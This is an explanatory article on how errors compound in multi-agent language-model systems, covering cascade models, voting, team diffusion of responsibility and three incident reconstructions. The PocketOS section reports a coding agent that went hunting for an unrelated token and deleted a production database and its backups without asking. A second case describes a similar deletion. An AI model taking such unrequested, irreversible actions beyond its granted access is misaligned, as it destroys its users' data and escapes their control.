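The second model has to average the probabilities before it applies the threshold. If it turned each sampled order into a verdict and took the majority, about 60% of the verdicts would be approvals, and the vote would usually repeat the mistake. The extra information changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If the fraud probability for order B were 0.08, the average would be 0.044 and the agent would approve the claim either way.

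Agents today mostly exchange prose, which may leave out the sender's doubts. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, warn that early errors can compound in ways that are hard to detect when a system doesn't carry uncertainty from one component to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, offer a partial remedy. They represent the messages between agents as a graph and estimate each step's reliability from its own uncertainty and the uncertainty it inherits from earlier messages. This raised the AUROC of the reliability estimates by a relative 6.1% on average, so an AUROC of 0.70 would become about 0.74. The next agent can learn from a reliability score that "order A" is doubtful, but it would need something like Finkel and colleagues' samples to learn that the alternative was order B.

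### Thresholds in a group

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a related problem in crowds, where each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. An observer would probably describe the first crowd as violent and the second as peaceful, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

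*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network in which each member sees only its own contacts and adopts a behavior once a certain share of them have. For example, six agents might work on one customer's file, each accepting a false note about the customer once at least 30% of the agents it reads have accepted it. One agent starts with the false note.

| Who reads whom | Thresholds | Share an agent sees | Agents that end up accepting |
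| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent reads two neighbours in a ring | All 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 6 |
| Every agent reads all the others | All 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Every agent reads all the others | One at 0.20, the rest at 0.30 | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 6 |

In the ring, each agent reads two neighbours, so one accepting neighbour is half of what it reads. That meets the threshold, and the note spreads to every agent. When every agent reads all the others, one accepting agent is only one in five, which is below the threshold, so the note doesn't spread. But if a single agent's threshold drops to 0.20, that agent accepts the note. The others then see two in five accepting, which meets their threshold, and they all accept it too.

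In this model, more connections give an error more routes but also reduce the weight of each source. Watts found that large cascades on random networks occur only in a middle range of connectivity. Near the top of that range, they are rare but reach most of the network. A team of agents with similar properties could contain its errors many times and then fail completely, with little warning from its record.

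### How far one statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false statement among language-model agents with probabilities instead of thresholds. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it. Let s be the probability that an agent has adopted it, β the chance that one adopting agent convinces a reader in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again. Then

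next s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s) × (1 − product of (1 − βsⱼ)),

where the product covers every agent j that this agent reads. The product is the chance that none of them convinces it.

With β at 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the statement in a round, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance. Extra connections can only help an error spread in this model, because each adopter makes a separate attempt and its influence isn't diluted by other connections, as it is in Watts's model.

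Even so, the experiments hint at some dilution. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents and got a β of 0.92 for a one-way chain, 0.67 for a star (in which one central agent exchanges messages with all the others) and 0.37 when every agent read all the others' messages. If β depended only on the agents, it should have been about the same in all three. The fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model had two adjustable parameters and each curve had only four points. The experiment tracked a meaningless codeword, so it measured how readily agents copied text, not whether they believed it.

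Xie and colleagues derive an early-warning condition from the model. An error should start to grow if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back on one another. For five agents, ρ is 4 when everyone reads everyone and 2 in a star. In a one-way chain it is 0, so the condition predicts no growth at all, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The condition describes growth through loops, and a chain has none. An error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end. A developer who relied on this condition would wrongly conclude that an ordinary pipeline was safe.

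The main measurements tracked how a plausible but outdated notice about a data source spread through teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. In star-shaped teams, adoption jumped as soon as the central agent accepted the notice, and in teams with a shared conversation, adoption was nearly complete within three steps. Giving one agent the role of reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

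The teams had only three or four agents, so "every agent" means two or three handovers. The first agent also had good reason to trust the notice, so the figures show how far a statement spreads once one agent has accepted it, but not how often agents accept a doubtful one.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error's spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that began with the central agent reached 100% of the team in both frameworks, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other. One agent in a team of four is 25% of the team, so if the worker figures are also shares of the team, the worker itself often failed to act on the statement. Part of the difference may therefore come from how readily different agents acted on the statement, and not only from their position.

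Xie and colleagues also claim that false beliefs become harder to correct over time, but their evidence is thin. They counted the rounds of contaminated messages before a correction and found 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But a later correction almost inevitably has more contaminated messages before it. To show that correction gets harder, they would have to measure how often corrections succeed at each step.

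### Agents that enlarge errors and agents that reduce them

A team of agents can adopt a false statement and still produce a correct final answer, because the statement may not matter to the answer or a later agent may correct for it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how factual errors affected accuracy in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates and parallel agents that vote. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent's input contained a factual error, and by 16 to 27 points when the same error reached all the agents through their shared input.

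As with von Neumann's unreliable parts, the agents can correct each other's errors only if those errors are independent. An error in a shared document leaves no correct majority to outvote it. When no error was introduced, the largest of the three models answered the most questions correctly in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the error.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict how much of an error would reach the end of a workflow. Their method, called REPA, measures each agent separately:

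1. Run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added.
2. At each agent, score how much the input differs between the two runs, and how much the output differs.
3. Fit one set of multipliers for how earlier agents' outputs change this agent's input, and another for how its input changes its output.
4. Multiply these together along the workflow to predict the difference in the final output.

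Suppose an error makes a difference of 0.40 in the first agent's input. If that agent has a multiplier of 0.5, it reduces the difference to 0.20. If it then passes its output directly to an agent with a multiplier of 1.3, the second agent increases the difference to 0.26. Yu and colleagues use matrices for the real calculation because they score four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. For example, an agent that receives a false fact might produce an off-topic answer.

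REPA ranked test conditions by susceptibility more accurately than a direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the initial one and ignores everything in between. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, against 0.47 for the regression. (A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put every test condition in the right order.) REPA's correlation varied by subject, from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. It was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the difference, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25. REPA can therefore help a developer choose the less susceptible of two designs, but it can't reliably predict how much error will get through.

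An agent's output may change a great deal only because its input did, so separating the two also helps find the source of a fault. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's role, REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only local differences. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent REPA selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

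All these scores depend on a language model's judgments of the differences between texts. The model's judgments agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucinations, or invented content (0.60). The main prediction results came from an earlier scoring procedure that this check didn't cover.

Some chains reduce errors at nearly every step. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or more models answer general-knowledge questions in turn, with each seeing all the earlier answers. They split each answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last. Their amplification factor, the last score divided by the first, was therefore 0.644.

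Factual accuracy fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Accuracy should normally rise when hallucination falls, so the two scores must measure different things. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely a claim resembles a list of reference facts. Later agents could lower it by dropping unusual claims or wording them more conventionally, without correcting any false ones. A factor of 0.644 therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the false claims disappeared.

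The agents studied by Jamshidi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues had different chances to notice an error, which may explain why the results look contradictory. A model may already be able to answer a question about photosynthesis correctly, but unless it can look up where a particular project's data is stored, it has little choice but to rely on other agents for the location.

### What "17.2 times" measures

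*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figures on error amplification in agent teams: agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, though it is easy to misread that way.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In the independent team, three agents worked in parallel without communicating, and a last step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised team, a coordinator assigned work to three agents and checked the results. The decentralised agents debated with one another, and the hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct contact between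 agents. All the arrangements had the same total budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

The paper defines two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, where failure means not completing the task. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the trace-level factor, which Kim and colleagues describe as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures. They estimate it by analysing the tokens in the run records, and a single agent has a value of 1.0 by definition. They give no formula for this factor, so the exact quantities behind the ratio are unclear.

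The table compares the two factors. The failure ratios follow from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate | Trace-level factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

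(Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than these averages imply.)

The trace-level factor can't be a ratio of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. Centralised teams had a factor of 4.4 but completed 46.3% of tasks, almost the same as the 46.6% for single agents. The paper's third measure, the rate of factual errors, shows a different pattern. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, and the other teams made 22.7% fewer on average.

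Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves an upper bound that the figure of 17.2 appears to exceed. If n agents work on separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, then the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most np, so the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. If a central reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

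With three agents and an error rate of 10%, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lowers that ratio to about 1.43. In this model, the ratio for three independent agents can never exceed 3, which is far below 17.2 and also below the 4.4 for centralised teams.

The bound still holds because it limits a ratio of failure probabilities, which the trace-level factor doesn't measure. Extra work has no such limit, because an agent can spend any number of tokens on a misunderstanding while the task fails only once. Banu describes 17.2 as a ratio of error rates, which doesn't match Kim and colleagues' definition, but also warns against putting the figure into the formula. In both the theorem and the data, independent agents do worse than agents whose work someone checks, though this ordering isn't universal. In a later web research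 test, independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trace-level factor helped predict success across their 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. In a regression that included their other measures, its coefficient was 0.014 (p = 0.658). If the factor had no effect, a coefficient at least this far from zero would appear about two times in three. They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does.

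The regression can't really settle this. The factor has one value for each arrangement, so it takes only five different values across all 260 combinations. The same is true of the number of agents, the overhead, the message density, the amount of duplicated work and the efficiency. Five arrangements allow at most four independent comparisons, which is too few to separate the direct effects of six measures. The non-significant result means that the factor added no detectable predictive value once the other measures were included. Neither this result nor a significant one would show whether errors passing between agents are harmful.

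One interaction term reached significance (p = 0.022), with high-factor arrangements doing relatively worse on tasks where a single agent already did well. It was no longer significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

The kind of task had a much larger effect than these average differences. Centralised teams raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research news, company filings and operations separately. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

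### When nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team can also let an error through without passing on anything false, if each leaves checking the complete result to the others. In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated, the evidence against an error was often in an agent's input, but no agent acted on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing the work contributes to this neglect. They call it diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present.

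In one of their tasks, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

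The measure of safety was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, that share was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the same model working alone, or from the team's results on a different task.

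A missed case in this experiment isn't always an error in the usual sense, because any program had to trade saving money against finding patients. The teams chose to save more money and miss more patients than the single agent did. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because they consider it fully informed.

They then had a language model check the run records for two kinds of lapse. The first was failing to test the complete program on patient data, so that nobody saw how many cases it missed. The second was seeing the harm but ignoring it, explaining it away or leaving it to someone else. Both were more common in teams, and they statistically accounted for a substantial part of the gap. If every coder stays within its assigned task and the manager only hands out tasks, no agent has the job of checking whether the whole program is safe. Developers often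 want agents to stay within their tasks, though, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also cause damage.

Many obvious remedies didn't reliably help on the sepsis task. A group chat closed part of the gap for two models. Having agents review one another's work was ineffective, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

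The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. With both changes, the teams' safety scores returned to the range of the single agents for every model, including in the worst tenth of runs. The safety lead alone worked for three of the five models, and the document alone gave smaller and less consistent gains.

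Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead had both the duty to look for faults and the authority to repair them in anyone's code. Reviewers could ask for changes, but each saw one part at a time, and a program can miss most of its patients even when every part does what its author intended. All five models in the study came from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether teams built on other companies' models would respond the same way.

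## Three incidents traced step by step

Investigators have reconstructed a few accidents in enough detail to show where a category or threshold made a difference, although they can't restart an accident from any step to see what changes, as researchers can with an agent's run. Two of the three incidents below involve self-driving cars, whose software doesn't use a language model to choose actions but does turn graded measurements into categories and categories into actions. In the third, a coding agent deleted a company's database.

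### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's logs and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

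The software put each object it detected into one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to drive along that lane. An object in the "other" category had no goal, and the software predicted it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

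| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
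| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. At 2.5 seconds, it had only a tenth of a second of history to work with because her category had just changed. A person walks about 15 centimetres in that time, which is very little evidence of a crossing. The software fell back on the usual goal of a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

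The categories therefore supplied the wrong goal, and each change of category removed the measurements that could have corrected it.

The NTSB report gives no scores, so we can't check whether the alternating labels came from a near-tie between two scores, like the near-ties between tokens. The software never assigned the label "pedestrian", and nothing in the evidence shows that the right category was a close runner-up, so the classification error can't be called small.

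Classifying the woman correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This was a design choice about a foreseeable case, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Hysteresis would have reduced the switching between labels, but it could also have kept the woman classified as a "vehicle", with the wrong goal.

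A second set of thresholds governed braking. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

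After that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The benefit of braking changes gradually, because a slower impact does less harm, but under this rule the braking dropped from the hardest allowed to almost none when a crash went from just avoidable to just unavoidable.

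In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. If the brakes had responded at once, but within both limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. The one-second suppression made the crash worse, but the best chance of avoiding her had passed before it began.

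The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react. The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, among other factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun testing with one person in each car instead of two, and it seldom reviewed video of its operators.

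The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

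After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the suppression, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact, left Volvo's safety systems on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no extra false alarms without the suppression, but it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so the false alarms might return at higher speeds.

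### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Then it set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, given how suddenly she entered the lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane, would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before. Almost five seconds before the car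 hit her, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either path would cross the car's own.

The dragging had a different cause. When the software detected a collision, it estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right of the car from the tracked object's position just before impact. At that moment the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar (laser) sensors used for this tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

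The software chose its response based on several variables, including the type of object the car had hit and the side of the impact. Because the software recorded a side impact, the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

The pull-over also depended on a second error, in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. Exponent calls the misidentified side of impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Under the rules it describes, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

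| Seconds after impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts, because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car paused for only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving off, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected after the pull-over had begun. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably been hit and then lost track of her. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

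As in Tempe, the software had kept changing the pedestrian's category before the impact. This time it made no difference to the pull-over, according to Exponent, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and large objects the same way. That coarse category prevented one error from affecting the response, but the division between front and side turned another into the wrong action. A further threshold limited the harm when the growing mismatch between the wheels triggered the degraded state. Without that, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

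She was in front of the left front wheel, so a small error in her position could have been enough to place her "beside the car". The public version of the analysis is heavily redacted and doesn't give the tracked position or the boundary between front and side, so the size of the error is unknown. Either way, the software's model of the scene after the collision was badly wrong, because it had no person under the car.

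The pedestrian was severely injured, and the published accounts don't distinguish the injuries caused by the Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pull-over, which the department believed had increased the risk of further injury. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. Connection problems probably prevented some regulators from seeing the video clearly.

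In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October accident. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the startup's production database, which its live service depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as 24 April. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long public post, reproduced in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine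 seconds*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent found a credential that didn't match. It chose to delete and recreate a storage volume without asking Crane, and it searched the company's files for a token, a password that programs use, that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane explains that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The company didn't know that the token could also delete storage at Railway, its hosting provider.

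The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the command deleted both.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked, in a reply quoted in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. If so, the cause was a false premise, the most common cause of decisive errors in the benchmark runs. But the agent wrote this explanation afterward, and it may not describe what produced the command. The command, which is firmer evidence, specified a volume by its identifier and contained nothing about staging or production, so it would have looked the same whether the agent was certain or guessing.

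No published account reports how confident the agent was, and no explicit threshold is known to have played a part. The mismatched credential was a minor obstacle, but it led the agent to a false belief about which system the command would affect. That was not a small error, and there is no evidence that the agent was close to deciding otherwise.

Suppose that losing the production database is 10,000 times as bad as interrupting Crane with a question. Under the escalation formula, the agent should then delete without asking only if it is more than 99.99% sure that the volume is safe to delete. Even a guess with a 99% chance of being right would have been far below that threshold. The record doesn't show whether the agent was wrongly certain or was unsure and went ahead anyway.

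Missing safeguards account for much of the damage. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the command regardless of the agent's assumptions, and Railway ran the command without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, blames the agent more, since nobody had told it to delete a database. He argues that people know staging and production are different even when the hosting system treats them alike, but that agents often miss the difference. Both companies had an interest in who was blamed, but both say the system made no distinction between the two environments when the command arrived.

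At first, the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice a mistake even if the agent doesn't detect it.

A similar case shows why calling an upstream error "small" can be misleading. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a new website when it erased the live system of an existing one, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) traces this to a "small setup mistake" on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev also points to an earlier decision to save money by having the new project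 share the old one's network. The laptop mistake may have been small, but the resulting classification was completely wrong because it treated a live system as safe to delete.

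## Measures that limit the damage

An engineer can limit the damage from an error by improving the estimate, changing how the agent decides, or making a wrong action less harmful. FP32 arithmetic and batch-invariant inference keep rounding differences out of the estimate, and passing on several answers preserves uncertainty that a single answer would hide. Escalation thresholds and hysteresis change how the agent decides. Once the refund agent has paid a claim twice, only a measure that makes the wrong action less harmful can help.

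### Voting on each step

If a model gives wrong answers partly by chance, a system can ask it several times and count the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule that stops as soon as one answer leads every other by k votes. With two possible answers, and votes that are each independently right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

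P = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The probability of the swapped sequence is ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so it is also the ratio of the chance of losing to the chance of winning. The average number of votes is k(2P − 1) ÷ (2p − 1).

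The table gives the results for k = 3.

| Chance that one vote is right | Chance that the right answer wins | Average number of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.70 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.60 | 77.1% | 8.1 |
| 0.51 | 53.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.40 | 22.9% | 8.1 |

When each vote has a 0.90 probability of being correct, voting removes nearly 99% of the errors. At 0.51, it removes 4% and takes more than twice as many votes. Reaching the same reliability at 0.51 as at 0.90 would require a lead of 165 votes, which takes about 8,200 votes on average. Below 0.50, voting makes the result worse.

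Near-ties between verdicts may need few safeguards. If the refund agent's threshold is at its indifference point, a wrong choice on a borderline claim costs about $1. But a near-tie in the votes doesn't always mean the stakes are low, because a model can also assign equal probability to two possible digits in a refund amount.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handled each move with a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current positions, and returned the next move and the new positions. About one in 1,000 of its shorter answers was wrong. At that rate, and with independent errors, a run would average about 1,000 errors without voting, about one with k = 2, and about 0.001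 with k = 3. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly.

The method required at least three calls per move. The task also suited it, because every step had one right answer, a program could compare answers exactly, and the strategy was in the prompt. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used voting in a similar way for a checksum calculation with 196 tool calls. It had a second model compute each step three times and took the majority value. Few of an agent's decisions are this easy to compare, since two sensible replies to a customer, for example, may not share a sentence.

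### When the votes share an error

One move in the MAKER run took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg, although ten smaller disks lay on it, and put disk 13 there. The voting rule counts only identical answers as agreeing, so the wrong votes were split between versions that wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and at the end.

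MAKER reduces shared errors by discarding suspicious answers. It rejects any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and requests a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more moves when long answers were allowed and badly formatted ones were repaired, and rejecting those answers reduced the number.

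No number of votes can overcome some shared errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 5% of refund claims come with a forged receipt that fools the agent in 80% of its runs. A large enough vote will approve practically all of those claims. The paper also gives the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

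n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between votes. This can never exceed 1/γ.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models, with a correlation of 0.591, were worth 1.65. Using different models helped, but far less than the number of answers would suggest.

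*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one. For the refund agent, opening the order history is likely to help more than asking the same model again about the same receipt.

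### Checks just before the action

Some wrong actions can be detected before they run. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a tool that checks shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The tool has the shell parse each command without executing it, a simple form of dry run, then checks that the named program exists and compares the command's options with the program's help text. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically taking 2.55 milliseconds per command.

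The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms, so Althoubi suggests letting them block a command and using the third only for warnings. Skipping one ambiguous type of option cut the false alarms to 7.0% and missed no additional errors, but the test contained no invalid options of that type that it could have missed.

How an agent specifies an action determines how easily a check can catch a mistake. When agents specified edits by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong text. They succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed cases, but the agent could see the failures and try again.

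These checks establish that an action is valid, not that it is right. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was valid.

An action can also become wrong between planning and execution. Suppose the refund agent reads that an order hasn't been refunded, and a colleague refunds it a second before the agent does. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to catch such changes in a database, for 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting access. In the main test, the researchers made a change at the worst moment. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others, such as a new entry in an audit record, were harmless.

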